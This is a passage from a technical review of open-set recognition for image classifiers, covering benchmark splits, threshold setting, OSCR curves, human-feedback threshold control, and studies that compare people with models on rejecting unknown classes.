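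Many open-set tests instead divide the classes of one dataset at random. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so a random split into six known and four unknown classes could make all the vehicles unknown, which is an easy test. It could also make cats known and dogs unknown, which is much harder. Results from different splits are not comparable, and an average over many splits does not show which kinds of split a method can handle.

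Some "unknown" test pictures also show known classes. A street photograph, for example, may contain a bus, which is a CIFAR-100 class. If a tenth of the supposedly unknown pictures belonged to known classes, a perfect detector would accept them and so appear to miss 10% of the unknowns. Its AUROC would be about 95% instead of 100%. For their CIFAR-100 tests, Li, Sha and colleagues left out 2,502 overlapping pictures from the near unknowns and 1,305 from the far ones.

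In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) designed three tests that control how similar the known and unknown classes are. They picked the classes from ImageNet using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree where "beagle" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". Each test also has "negative" classes, which a developer may use as outliers in training and validation.

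| Test | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes (test only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals, such as vehicles and food |
| P2 | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same broad groups | 164 from the same broad groups |

In P1 the known classes are hard to tell apart but the unknowns should be easy to reject, and P3 is the reverse. The tree groups classes by meaning, and Palechor and colleagues acknowledge that classes close together in it don't necessarily look alike.

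### Keeping validation and test unknowns apart

Testing a detector on the same unknown classes used in training can make it look better than it is. Bisgin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on P1 with the entropic open-set loss, using the negative classes as outliers. When they set the softmax confidence threshold so that the network accepted 1% of new pictures from the negative classes, it accepted and correctly labelled 60.5% of the dog pictures. This fell to 40.8% when they instead set the threshold to accept 1% of pictures from the unknown classes, which it had not seen in training.

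The unknown classes should have been easier than the negatives, since a truck looks less like a dog than a wolf does. A network that had never trained on the negatives did do better on the unknowns, at 31.9% compared with 19.1% on the negatives. Testing the first network only on classes from its training would therefore have made it look about 20 points better than it was on new ones.

### Fixing the threshold

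The usual rule is to set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known pictures. This requires no unknown pictures, but it does not control the miss rate (the share of unknown pictures that the detector accepts). *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports miss rates from 60% to 96% under this rule on the OpenOOD benchmark.

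To control the miss rate, a developer needs stand-ins for the unknowns. One option is to hold back part of the known data. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026), a paper on identifying people by their veins, sets the threshold with pictures of people the researchers kept out of the system's register.

Researchers disagree about whether tests should include predicting the threshold. *COSTARR* (2025) uses Operational Open-Set Accuracy, which requires the developer to predict a working threshold before seeing the test data. *SmoothOperator* (2026) avoids this measure because it requires a substitute set of unknowns, often from a different dataset. That objection is reasonable when comparing methods, but a developer deploying one still has to predict a threshold. A threshold chosen for one site may also not suit another. In face matching, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus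 Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that the ideal threshold varies with the software, the conditions and the people, so each deployment needs its own.

The right threshold also depends on how common unknown pictures are. Suppose that a system receives 10,000 pictures, with a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%:

| | 2% unknown | 20% unknown |
|---|---|---|
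| Unknown pictures | 200 | 2,000 |
| Unknown pictures rejected | 120 | 1,200 |
| Unknown pictures accepted | 80 | 800 |
| Known pictures wrongly rejected | 490 | 400 |
| Total alarms | 610 | 1,600 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 19.7% | 75.0% |
| Share of accepted pictures that are unknown | 0.9% | 9.5% |

When 2% of the pictures come from unknown classes, about four out of five alarms are false alarms on pictures of known classes. When 20% come from unknown classes, three out of four alarms from the same detector are right, but it misses ten times as many unknowns.

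The AUROC and the detection and false alarm rates are the same in both columns, so a developer has to estimate the share of unknowns separately and can't take it from a test set. The test set for P1, for example, has 8,300 unknown pictures and only 5,800 known ones.

*C2AE* (2019), which introduced a reconstruction-based open-set model, picks the threshold $\theta$ that minimises the overall chance of a wrong decision,

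$$p_u\, m(\theta) + (1 - p_u)\, f(\theta)$$

where $p_u$ is the share of unknown pictures, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. This treats both errors as equally bad. In the example with 2% unknowns, the detector makes 80 + 490 = 570 wrong decisions, while a system that accepted everything would make only 200. By this rule the developer should switch the detector off. If accepting an unknown picture costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, the detector is worth having when $80c + 490 < 200c$, which means that $c$ must be above about 4.1. With 20% unknowns, it is worth having even if both errors cost the same.

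### Reporting naming and rejection together

The open-set classification rate curve (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues designed, combines the two things a user needs from the system. For each threshold $\theta$ on the acceptance score $S$, it plots the correct classification rate against the miss rate:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known pictures with the right label and } S \ge \theta}{\text{all known pictures}}$$

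$$m(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown pictures with } S \ge \theta}{\text{all unknown pictures}}$$

Papers on OSCR call $m$ the false positive rate. A known picture counts as a success only if the system accepts it and labels it correctly. At the right-hand end of the curve, the system accepts everything, so the correct classification rate equals ordinary accuracy.

In the invented ten-picture test from the first section, the classifier might label the horse "deer" and the other four known pictures correctly. With a threshold of 0.50 on the detection score, the system would then accept four known pictures, three of them correctly labelled, and two of the five unknown ones. That gives a correct classification rate of 60% at a miss rate of 40%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, the system also rejects the horse and those two unknown pictures, so the correct classification rate stays at 60% and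 the miss rate falls to zero. The AUROC is 84% whatever labels the classifier gives. If all five labels were wrong, the AUROC would still be 84%, but the OSCR curve would lie flat at zero.

A high AUROC can also hide poor rejection at the threshold that a developer needs. Bisgin and colleagues compared two scores on one network, which they had trained on P1 with an extra "none" class:

| Score | AUROC | CCR at 0.1% miss rate | CCR at 1% | CCR at 10% |
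|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 96.8% | 2.3% | 48.0% | 64.6% |
| OpenMax | 91.5% | 31.1% | 55.5% | 61.3% |

The largest logit has the better AUROC and is slightly better at a miss rate of 10%. For a developer who can accept only one unknown picture in a thousand, it is almost useless, because the system would reject or mislabel nearly all of the dogs. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a few unknown pictures with very high logits hardly affect it, but they force a strict threshold up. (In P1, a miss rate of 0.1% means about eight pictures, so the figures in that column are less certain than the others.)

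Some papers reduce the OSCR curve to the area under it, which brings back the same problem. Bisgin and colleagues also object that some curves don't extend to low miss rates. On P3, no threshold on the softmax confidence of an ordinary network could reduce the miss rate to 1%, because too many unknown pictures had confidences that the computer rounded to 100%. *SmoothOperator* reports the area but adds the correct classification rate at a miss rate of 5%, which is more useful to someone picking a threshold. Even a full curve averages over the known classes, and Palechor and colleagues warn that one class may always be classified correctly while another never is.

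### How the choice of test changes the verdict

The three ImageNet tests lead to different conclusions about the same methods. The table gives Bisgin and colleagues' correct classification rates at a miss rate of 10%. The last row shows the ordinary network's accuracy when it accepts every input.

| Training and score | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 55.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
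| Ordinary, largest logit | 65.6% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, OpenMax | 61.6% | 41.6% | 54.6% |
| Entropic open-set loss, softmax confidence | 66.7% | 47.6% | 56.8% |
| Entropic open-set loss, OpenMax | 67.2% | 50.1% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary, no rejection | 67.8% | 68.3% | 77.7% |

Open-set methods appear to work very well on P1, where the best combination rejects 90% of the unknowns and loses almost none of the correct labels. On P3, the same combination gains only three points over plain softmax confidence and falls about 20 points short of the ordinary network's accuracy. Using the largest logit helps a lot on P1 but slightly worsens results on P3. A developer whose unknowns will resemble the known classes should expect results closer to those on P3.

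All of these networks are ResNet-50s without large-scale pre-training, so newer networks would probably score higher. The experiment is better evidence of how much the choice of unknown classes matters than of how well current systems perform.

### Should a detector reject wrong labels on known classes?

In the example with 2% unknowns, the system accepts 9,310 known pictures. If it labels 90% of them correctly, users see 931 wrong labels on known pictures and 80 on unknown ones. A developer who wants to protect users from wrong labels would gain far more from catching the errors on known pictures.

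This supports the view of Zhu and colleagues that a detector should reject every wrong label. They object that a detector scores better on standard tests for accepting a picture from a known class, even when the classifier has mislabelled it. They propose a detection error rate instead, which is the number of correctly labelled pictures the system rejects plus the number of wrongly labelled pictures it accepts, divided by the number of test pictures.

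They measured this on 45 classifiers, with four datasets of unknown classes and four of known ones, including distorted and stylised pictures. No detector consistently beat softmax confidence by a clear margin. On VGG19, an older convolutional network, they set each threshold to accept 99% of the correctly labelled training pictures. The average error rate was 31.8% for softmax confidence, 33.7% for ReAct and 68.3% for ViM, which combines features with logits. When the thresholds accepted 95%, ReAct had a slightly lower error rate than softmax confidence (21.2% against 21.8%). On the transformer Swin-B, ViM was the best method, but it beat softmax confidence by only 0.14 points.

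There are also good reasons to keep the two tasks separate. Palechor and colleagues point out that accepting an unknown picture and confusing two known classes have different consequences. If a system mistakes a dog for a cat, a second look or a better classifier can fix the error, but a fox from outside the known classes may require a new class or a different specialist. A combined error rate also depends on the mix of known and unknown test pictures. Zhu and colleagues give the unknown datasets half the weight in their average, but unknown pictures are rare in many real systems.

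The two-threshold rule of Li, Sha and colleagues is a compromise because it checks separately whether a picture is familiar and whether its label can be trusted. To assess the two decisions together, they measure the risk, which is the share of accepted pictures that either come from an unknown class or come from a known class but get the wrong label. In the example with 90% accuracy, the risk is 10.8% when 2% of the pictures are from unknown classes and 18.6% when 20% are.

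One way to compare systems without fixing the thresholds is to average the risk over every possible share of accepted known pictures, using the lowest-risk pair of thresholds for each share. For an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, adding a k-NN score to softmax confidence lowered this average from 36.8% to 33.5% with far unknowns, but only from 20.3% to 19.7% with near ones.

Joint assessment can also reverse the ranking of two training methods. Li, Sha and colleagues compared ordinary training with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another. CutMix gave slightly higher accuracy and a better AUROC when handwritten digits were the unknowns, but it made confidence a worse guide to the network's mistakes. Ordinary training scored better on the joint measures.

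In a more realistic trial, the researchers chose the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 pictures as the unknowns, and then tested them on handwritten digits. The two-threshold rule had an F1 score of 26.0, about one point higher than the better of the two scores used alone (24.9). It would have reached 31.9, about six points higher, if the researchers had chosen the thresholds on the digits.

### Adjusting the threshold with human labels

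A developer can reduce this mismatch by collecting labels once the system is in use. Vishwakarma and colleagues designed a method to keep the miss rate below a limit, such as 5%, while sending as few pictures as possible to human experts.

At first, experts check whether each picture belongs to a known class. Later, they check only the pictures the system rejects and a random sample of those it accepts, for example 20%. Without this sample, they would not find any pictures from unknown classes that the system wrongly accepts.

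Each missed unknown in the sample stands for several others. With a 20% sample, it counts five times. Suppose that experts find 90 unknowns among the rejected pictures and two in the sample of accepted ones. The estimated number of misses is 10 and the estimated total is 100, so the estimated miss rate is 10%. The system repeats this calculation for many possible thresholds $\lambda$ on the acceptance score and uses the lowest one that satisfies

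$$\hat{m}(\lambda) + \psi \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{m}$ is the estimated miss rate, $\alpha$ is the limit and $\psi$ is a safety margin that shrinks as experts find more unknowns. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with a probability the developer chooses, the true miss rate stays below the limit at all times after a short initial period. Until the margin is small enough, experts continue to check everything.

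This start-up phase can be long when unknowns are rare. In simulations with a 5% limit, the system needed an average of 1,770 pictures before it could accept any automatically if 20% were unknown, and 14,167 if 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 unknown pictures. At 2% unknown, the system would therefore need about 17,700 pictures, more than the whole stream in the earlier example. (The simulations used a smaller margin than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.)

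The method controls only the miss rate. If the score separates known and unknown pictures poorly, the system meets the limit by sending most known pictures to the experts too. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) therefore also uses the experts' labels to train a new score. In a CIFAR-10 test that started from the energy score, this eventually raised the acceptance rate for known pictures by more than 40% compared with adjusting the threshold alone.

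The guarantee applies only if the unknown pictures keep coming from the same mixture of classes. Their share of the stream may change, since the miss rate is measured only on unknown pictures, but a switch from house numbers to foxes can push the miss rate above the limit. The system can adapt by using only the most recent unknowns, but it then needs a wider safety margin. After such a switch in Yamada and colleagues' tests, the miss rate initially exceeded the limit by more with the newly trained score than with the fixed one, because the newly trained score had specialised in the old unknowns, but it recovered quickly.

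Both methods also assume that the experts are right. This matters most for the near unknowns that the system accepts, which people may also find hardest. If the experts had recognised only one of the two unknowns in the sample above, the estimated miss rate would have been 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, instead of 10%.

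## Testing people and models on the same unknown classes

A system that relies on people to catch unknown classes only works if people can tell that a class is unknown. Researchers often assume they can. For example, Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*, write that people are better than every open-set algorithm at telling whether an object belongs to a given task. This is plausible for everyday objects, but there is little direct evidence for it.

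A direct test would show the same pictures to people, a standard network and an open-set model, and allow all three to reject them. Such studies are rare. The closest is *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a test built around ten mammals, including tigers, zebras and bears. It contains 100 pictures of unrelated things, such as trucks and textures, and 100 of close relatives of the ten mammals, such as donkeys. The correct response is to reject all 200.

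Lee and colleagues assumed that people give that answer and did not measure whether they do. They asked crowd workers only about cropped and distorted pictures of the ten mammals, apart from check pictures that showed none of the ten. They discarded the answers of workers who failed to reject the check pictures, which is sensible quality control for labelling but removes the mistakes that a test of human rejection would need to count.

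The results for the models are still useful. Lee and colleagues measured the Hellinger distance between the ideal answer and the model's probabilities for the ten mammals and "reject". It runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers with nothing in common. If a model gives rejection a probability of $a$ when it should certainly reject, the distance is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{a}}$. These are the average distances for DenseNet, a convolutional network:

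| Rejection score | Ordinary pictures of the ten mammals | Close relatives | Unrelated things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (spread of the probabilities) | 0.094 | 0.819 | 0.813 |
| OpenMax | 0.093 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| k-NN | 0.272 | 0.615 | 0.612 |

A distance of 0.819 corresponds to a rejection probability of about 11%, and one of 0.615 to about 39%. The k-NN score was therefore better on unknown classes but worse on known ones. The paper's discussion has this the other way round, but its results table is clear. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, OpenMax did much worse than softmax on close relatives (0.960 against 0.671). The best pairing of network and score, out of five networks and eight scores, took the desired action on an average of 526 of the 900 test pictures. A person who behaved as Lee and colleagues assume would get nearly all of them right, but nobody tested whether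 people behave this way.

### Ten class names and 3,780 small pictures

Fort and colleagues tested only one person, who was one of the paper's authors. In April 2021, over three sessions, the author viewed a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test pictures. Each screen showed 20 pictures, each equally likely to come from either dataset, and the author clicked on those that seemed to belong to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The author used only the class names and did not look at any training pictures.

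| Session | Pictures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 1,140 | 96.1% |
| 25 April | 1,700 | 95.7% |
| 27 April | 940 | 96.0% |

The average, weighted by the number of pictures, is 95.9%. This looks like a tie with the pre-trained transformer's 96.2%, but that network had to accept CIFAR-100 classes and reject CIFAR-10 ones. The author did the reverse, which Fort and colleagues acknowledge is easier for a person because there are only ten classes to remember. The models with the same task did as follows:

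| Who or what decided | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The author | 95.9% |
| Convolutional network (BiT-M R50x1), softmax confidence | 85.9% |
| The same network, Mahalanobis score | 95.5% |
| ViT on top of a ResNet, softmax confidence | 97.8% |
| The same network, Mahalanobis score | 98.5% |
| CLIP, given only the ten class names | 89.2% |

The author's 95.9% should therefore be compared with 98.5%. The author did far better than the convolutional network with softmax confidence and about as well as the same network when it used feature distances. CLIP had the information most similar to the author's, because it also received ten names and no CIFAR-10 training pictures, and it did clearly worse.

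Some of the author's errors may be due to mistakes in the dataset. Fort and colleagues found a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer" and a tractor labelled "truck" among the CIFAR-10 pictures. Someone who correctly rejected that fox would have been marked wrong. Many vans also appear in both the CIFAR-10 class "automobile" and the CIFAR-100 class "bus", so some vehicles have no right answer.

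### Yes-or-no answers and graded scores

The author's AUROC and the models' AUROCs still don't measure quite the same thing. A model gives each picture a score on a fine scale, while the author either clicked or didn't. Treating the clicks as scores with two values leaves many pairs of pictures tied, and the AUROC counts each tie as half a success.

Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Take a random unknown picture and a random known one. The person ranks them correctly by rejecting the unknown picture and accepting the known one, which has a probability of $d(1-f)$. They tie if the person rejects both, with probability $df$, or accepts both, with probability $(1-d)(1-f)$. So

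$$\text{AUROC} = d(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[df + (1-d)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1 + d - f}{2}$$

An AUROC of 95.9% means that $d - f$ is 91.8 percentage points, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate average 4.1%. With equal numbers of known and unknown pictures, this average gives about 155 mistakes in 3,780.

Turning a graded score into yes-or-no answers usually lowers the AUROC. The invented ten-picture test in the first section had an AUROC of 84%. With a threshold of 0.50, the detection rate was 60% and the false alarm rate 20%, so the yes-or-no answers alone would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.6 − 0.2)/2, or 70%. With a threshold of 0.25, their AUROC would be 80%. A person's clicks lose information in the same way, because a picture the person nearly rejected counts the same as an obvious ship.

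One remedy is to turn the model's scores into yes-or-no answers as well. Fort and colleagues report that their best network with the Mahalanobis score had a false alarm rate of 6.9% when it detected 95% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. By the formula, that gives an AUROC of 94.1%, slightly below the author's 95.9%. (Another threshold might do a little better.)

The other remedy is to estimate what the author would have scored with graded answers. Psychologists often assume that the sense of familiarity follows two bell curves of equal width, one for known and one for unknown pictures, and that a person rejects whatever falls below some point. If so, clicks with an AUROC of 95.9% imply a graded AUROC of at least 99.3%. This is only a rough guide, because it depends on the shape of the curves, which nobody measured. But both conversions put the author level with or slightly ahead of the best model,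 while the published figures suggest the author is behind.

These results show little about people in general. The 3,780 pictures are enough to estimate this one author's AUROC to within about 0.6 points, but one person's results can't show how much people differ. A machine-learning researcher has also probably seen many CIFAR pictures before, even without studying any for the test.

### Dermatologists and skin-lesion algorithms

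The best evidence from a proper group of people comes from medicine. In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran a public competition for algorithms that diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. The organisers' paper, *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022), describes the competition and a test of 18 dermatologists.

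The teams received 25,331 training pictures of eight conditions, including melanoma, ordinary moles (nevi) and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The 8,238 test pictures also showed conditions absent from the training data, such as scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections. Algorithms were supposed to put all of these in a ninth category, "not trained", which the teams knew about in advance. Sixty-four teams submitted 129 sets of predictions from pictures alone.

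The dermatologists came from several countries, and each had used a dermatoscope daily for at least two years. They first practised on 90 of the training pictures, then sorted test pictures into the same nine categories, 30 at a time. Each group of 30 was meant to contain five from the "not trained" category, though the dermatologists did not know the mix. They gave 2,460 answers on 1,269 pictures. The table shows the share of correct answers:

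| | Not trained | Nevi | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 26% | 56% | 70% | 62% |
| All algorithms | 6% | 76% | 80% | 58% |
| Top three algorithms | 1% | 76% | 91% | 70% |

The top three algorithms were better than the average dermatologist at naming most of the eight known conditions, and almost never recognised an unknown one. The dermatologists did much better on unknown conditions than the algorithms, but they still missed about three quarters of them. (The 95% confidence interval for their 26% runs from 17% to 35%.)

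A detection rate alone could be misleading, because rejecting more pictures of every kind can raise it. Combalia and colleagues therefore also compared detection and false alarm rates together, and the dermatologists also had a higher summary AUROC.

The top 25 algorithms put 11% of the "not trained" pictures in the right category. Combalia and colleagues compare this with random guessing among nine options, but a better comparison is how often the same algorithms chose "not trained" for the eight known conditions. They did so 5% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for nevi to 8% for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. An 11% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate correspond to an AUROC of 53% for the yes-or-no decision, which is only slightly better than chance.

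The top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of the pictures in the "not trained" category as malignant: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Most of these lesions were benign, so a clinic that followed the algorithms would have done many unnecessary biopsies. The algorithms classified scars as basal cell carcinoma 44% of the time, probably because both are pink. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this kind of error, since a scar has one of the features that usually count towards that cancer. The comparison with dermatologists covers only correct answers, so it does not show how many of these lesions the dermatologists would have called malignant.

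Several teams tried to prepare for unknown conditions. The winners trained on extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts, an approach much like Outlier Exposure. Others let the network assign a low probability to every class, or used the spread of the softmax probabilities. The winning algorithm still recognised only 1.6% of the unknown conditions. The scoring may be part of the reason, because teams were ranked on their average accuracy over the nine categories. Matching the dermatologists' 26% would have added less than three points to the winner's score.

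The networks and the dermatologists had both seen pictures of the eight known conditions, but the dermatologists had also spent years looking at scars and eczema. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what a clinic would get from each, but it is a poor measure of how well people and networks learn to reject unknown classes from the same experience. The competition is also old, and stronger networks would probably do better now. The dermatologists might also do better in practice, where they could examine and question the patient instead of working from a single photograph.

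### Pictures that people cannot read

People also reject pictures for reasons unrelated to unknown classes. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Ali Borji heavily altered CIFAR-10 pictures that a network had labelled correctly, without changing the network's label. At the strongest setting, the altered pictures look like coloured noise. Five people tried to name the objects, with the option of answering "Cannot tell".

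People named 85% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, and chose "Cannot tell" for 83% of those. The network was right every time, with nearly 100% confidence. The pilot collected 260 answers, only 12 of them for the most heavily altered pictures, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop in people's accuracy is too large to be due to chance.

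Borji set three detectors to a false alarm rate of 5%. Softmax confidence and the energy score flagged none of the altered pictures, while the Mahalanobis score flagged all of them. On real pictures of house numbers, an unknown class, softmax confidence flagged 53% and the Mahalanobis score flagged 70%.

The way the pictures were altered nearly guaranteed softmax confidence's detection rate of zero. The procedure lowered the network's loss on the correct class, which keeps confidence high, while the detector flags only low confidence. Some feature-distance scores also did poorly. A k-NN score flagged none of the standard altered pictures, and the Mahalanobis score caught only 43–50% on a small vision transformer.

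The pictures also come from known classes, so a developer who wants to reject only new classes would have to count the Mahalanobis score's alarms as false alarms, even though no person could check the labels. But if users are supposed to confirm the network's labels, the system has good reason to reject a picture they can't read. The pilot is evidence about that situation, and doesn't show how well the five people would have recognised a fox.

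### Naming distorted objects

Most large comparisons between people and networks test how well they name objects. In *LAION-C*, the best models matched or beat the best people at recognising objects under artificial distortions such as stickers, mosaics and overlapping shapes. In earlier tests of this kind, people had usually done better.

The test contained no unknown classes, so it doesn't show whether models have also caught up at rejecting them, and a standard classifier was not penalized for being unable to reject. Models that are good at naming may not be good at rejecting. In the skin-lesion competition, the algorithms that were best at naming were among the worst at rejecting.

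The same limit applies to much larger collections of human answers. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), 2,571 people gave 511,400 labels to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 for each picture. This was 135 times as many answers as in the test by Fort and colleagues, which used some of the same pictures. But participants had to choose one of the ten classes, so the mislabelled fox would have received about 50 wrong labels. Disagreement among the labels may hint that a picture is unusual, as a spread of softmax probabilities can, but participants could not answer that it belonged to none of the classes.

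When people have to choose a label, they can pick the same ones as a network. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) describes an experiment with 48 pictures that had misled a network. Participants saw all 48 of the network's labels at once and picked the best one for each picture. Most participants (88%) chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. For 63% of the pictures, that label was among the people's five most popular choices, against about 10% by chance. This suggests that the network was responding to something people can also see. Participants could not answer "none of these", so the results don't show whether they would have accepted the labels if they had had that option.

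"Out-of-distribution" also has no clear meaning for people, because they learn from a lifetime of looking at things rather than from a fixed set of training pictures, as a network does. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore count a distortion as further out of distribution the more it lowers people's accuracy. They applied this definition to 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, and people did better than chance on 54 of them.

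Xu and colleagues use "near-OOD" for mild difficulty and "far-OOD" for severe difficulty. With unknown classes, however, the near ones are harder, so a reader who compares the two literatures by their labels will get the results backwards.

### How people reject

Psychologists have long studied how people learn categories, mostly with simpler tasks than these. Their theories suggest how a person can reject a fox, though none of the image tests above measured whether people do it this way.

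In one family of theories, known as exemplar models, a person compares a new object with remembered examples of each category. The similarity between an object $x$ and a category $C$ is

$$s(x, C) = \sum_{i \in C} e^{-c\, d(x, x_i)}$$

where $d(x, x_i)$ is the distance between the object and a remembered example $x_i$, and $c$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Nearby examples count for much more than distant ones.

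Suppose $c = 1$ and a fox lies at distances of 1, 2 and 2 from three remembered dogs. Its similarity to dogs is 0.37 + 0.14 + 0.14, or about 0.64. Someone who accepts anything above 0.5 would call it a dog. If they also remember three foxes, at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, its similarity to foxes is 2.03, about three times its similarity to dogs. Since "fox" is not on the list, the person rejects the picture.

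People's main advantage with everyday objects is probably that they already know what the objects are. They can recognize a fox as a fox, so they rarely need to notice that it is unlike all dogs. Fort and colleagues compare the author's familiarity with the ten classes to what large transformers gain from pre-training. People also know the names of thousands of things outside those ten classes, and names of this kind helped CLIP.

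People can also take account of how much a category varies. Dogs range from chihuahuas to Great Danes, while adult zebras are all about the same size, so an unfamiliar animal half the usual height could still be a dog but is unlikely to be an adult zebra. The k-NN score works much like an exemplar model. The Mahalanobis score allows for variation, but it uses a single covariance matrix for all classes, so it can't reflect that dogs vary more than zebras. Allowing for variation can also lead to mistakes, since a person with a broad idea of "dog" may accept a jackal as one.

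All of this works less well when a person has few examples to draw on. Someone who has never heard of a Denison barb cannot reject the label "electric ray" by recognising the fish, and must rely on knowing what an electric ray looks like. People do miss such cases, since the ImageNet pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected had all passed human checks.

Expert categories such as skin conditions are even harder, because the conditions can look alike and vary a lot between patients. For some lesions, the organisers of the skin-lesion competition needed a tissue sample to settle the diagnosis. Even a dermatologist who knows eczema well may be unable to tell it from a cancer in a single photograph. An ordinary user, who remembers fewer examples, would presumably do worse than the dermatologists' 26%.

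People can recognize an object and still not know whether it belongs to a listed class if the list is unclear. For example, they can't tell from the name "truck" that CIFAR-10 leaves out pickups. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing animal classes that have a scientific definition and that most people recognize by sight, and two zoologists checked the choice. Developers usually have to work with existing classes, so they can only write down what each one includes and excludes.

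### Designing a fair comparison

People and models should have the same answer options. For a ten-class system, both should have ten labels and "none of these", with a separate button for pictures that are too poor to judge. Participants should also rate how sure they are, such as from 1 for "certainly on the list" to 6 for "certainly not". Researchers can then calculate a graded AUROC and an OSCR curve for people, as they would for a model. If they can only collect yes-or-no answers, they should compare people and the model at the same false alarm rate.

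Viewing time can affect whether people outperform models. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) reports a test in which 25 people named ten kinds of everyday object, such as mugs and plungers. When they saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, they were right 92% of the time and outperformed all the convolutional networks. At 50 milliseconds, they were right 86% of the time and still outperformed the convolutional networks. The three newest models were slightly more accurate than people at that speed, but the evidence for a real difference was weak. Brief exposures are useful for studying how vision works, but a developer who wants to know whether users will catch an unknown class should give them as much time as they would have at work.

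In a second experiment from the same study, people did about as well when they could type any name as when they chose from a list, while models did worse without extra training on the ten classes. Free naming suits a test of unknown classes because it separates two kinds of mistake. If a participant accepts a picture of a fox as a dog, the typed name shows whether they misidentified the animal ("dog") or recognized it but misunderstood the list ("fox").

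It is hard to give people and models the same experience, because adults can't forget classes they already know, such as foxes. This doesn't matter when choosing between a person and a model for a particular job, since each should be tested with the knowledge it would have in use. To compare how well they learn to reject unknown classes, researchers need classes that are new to both, such as invented objects, and should show people the same training pictures as the network. They also have to check what a pre-trained network has already seen.

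The share of unknown pictures in a test should also be realistic. It was half in the CIFAR test and about a sixth in the dermatologists' test. In a system where only 2% of pictures are unknown, people may stop looking for them, and a test with half unknowns would then overestimate how well people detect them.

The number of people matters as much as the number of pictures. Researchers should report each participant's results, because an average can hide a few people who are very good at rejecting and many who are not. They should also measure how much people agree with each other, since this agreement gives a ceiling for judging the models. Xu and colleagues found that people's mistakes on distorted pictures resembled other people's mistakes more than any model's did. Researchers can exclude participants who fail attention checks, as long as the checks don't use unknown classes. Independent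 experts should check the labels of the test pictures before participants see them, so that a person who rejects a fox labelled "cat" gets credit for it.

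## Training an open-set model on human reaction times

A picture that people take longer to recognise is probably easy to confuse with another class. Huang and colleagues used people's reaction times to train an open-set model. They reported that it rejected more than twice as many pictures from unknown classes as the same network with ordinary training.

### The matching task

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each question showed five reference pictures of one class in a top row and five more pictures in a bottom row. The participant looked along the bottom row from left to right and chose the first picture of the reference class, or a sixth option if there was none. A timer ran from when the question appeared until the participant answered.

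Suppose the top row shows five dogs, and the bottom row shows four trucks followed by a dog. If the participant takes six seconds to pick the dog, that time counts as a measure of how hard the picture of the dog is to recognise.

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 42 of their 335 ImageNet classes to be unknown. They timed people on 40 of the 293 known classes and on none of the unknown ones, since training on unknown classes would have invalidated the test. Other known classes stood in for new ones, as the trucks do in the example.

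Each survey had 25 questions, including five very easy ones to check attention. The researchers dropped participants who failed three or more of these and discarded reaction times above 28 seconds. They collected 211,074 reaction times and sampled 121,073 for training. This sample covered 12,428 pictures, each with an average time based on about ten measurements.

These times measure difficulty only roughly. Someone who works from left to right takes longer to reach a dog in fifth place than the same dog in first place, and the paper describes no correction for this. Entering the answer also takes time. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) estimates that finding the right button and moving the mouse added about a second to people's times on CIFAR-10 pictures, which had a median of one or two seconds. Averaging reduces such noise but may not remove it.

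The experiment also does not support the paper's claim that people outperform all open-set algorithms. The questions whose right answer was the sixth option came closest to testing this claim, because participants had to reject all five pictures. Huang and colleagues used these questions as a quality check and left the answers out of the training data. Even on these questions, participants could look at five examples of the class while deciding, which a user of a classifier usually can't do.

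### A network with five exits

Most networks do the same amount of computation for every picture, so they have nothing comparable to a reaction time. Huang and colleagues therefore used Multi-Scale DenseNet (MSD-Net), a convolutional network with five classifiers at increasing depths. If an early classifier is confident enough, the network can stop there and skip the deeper layers. The number of the classifier where it stops, from one to five, serves as the network's reaction time.

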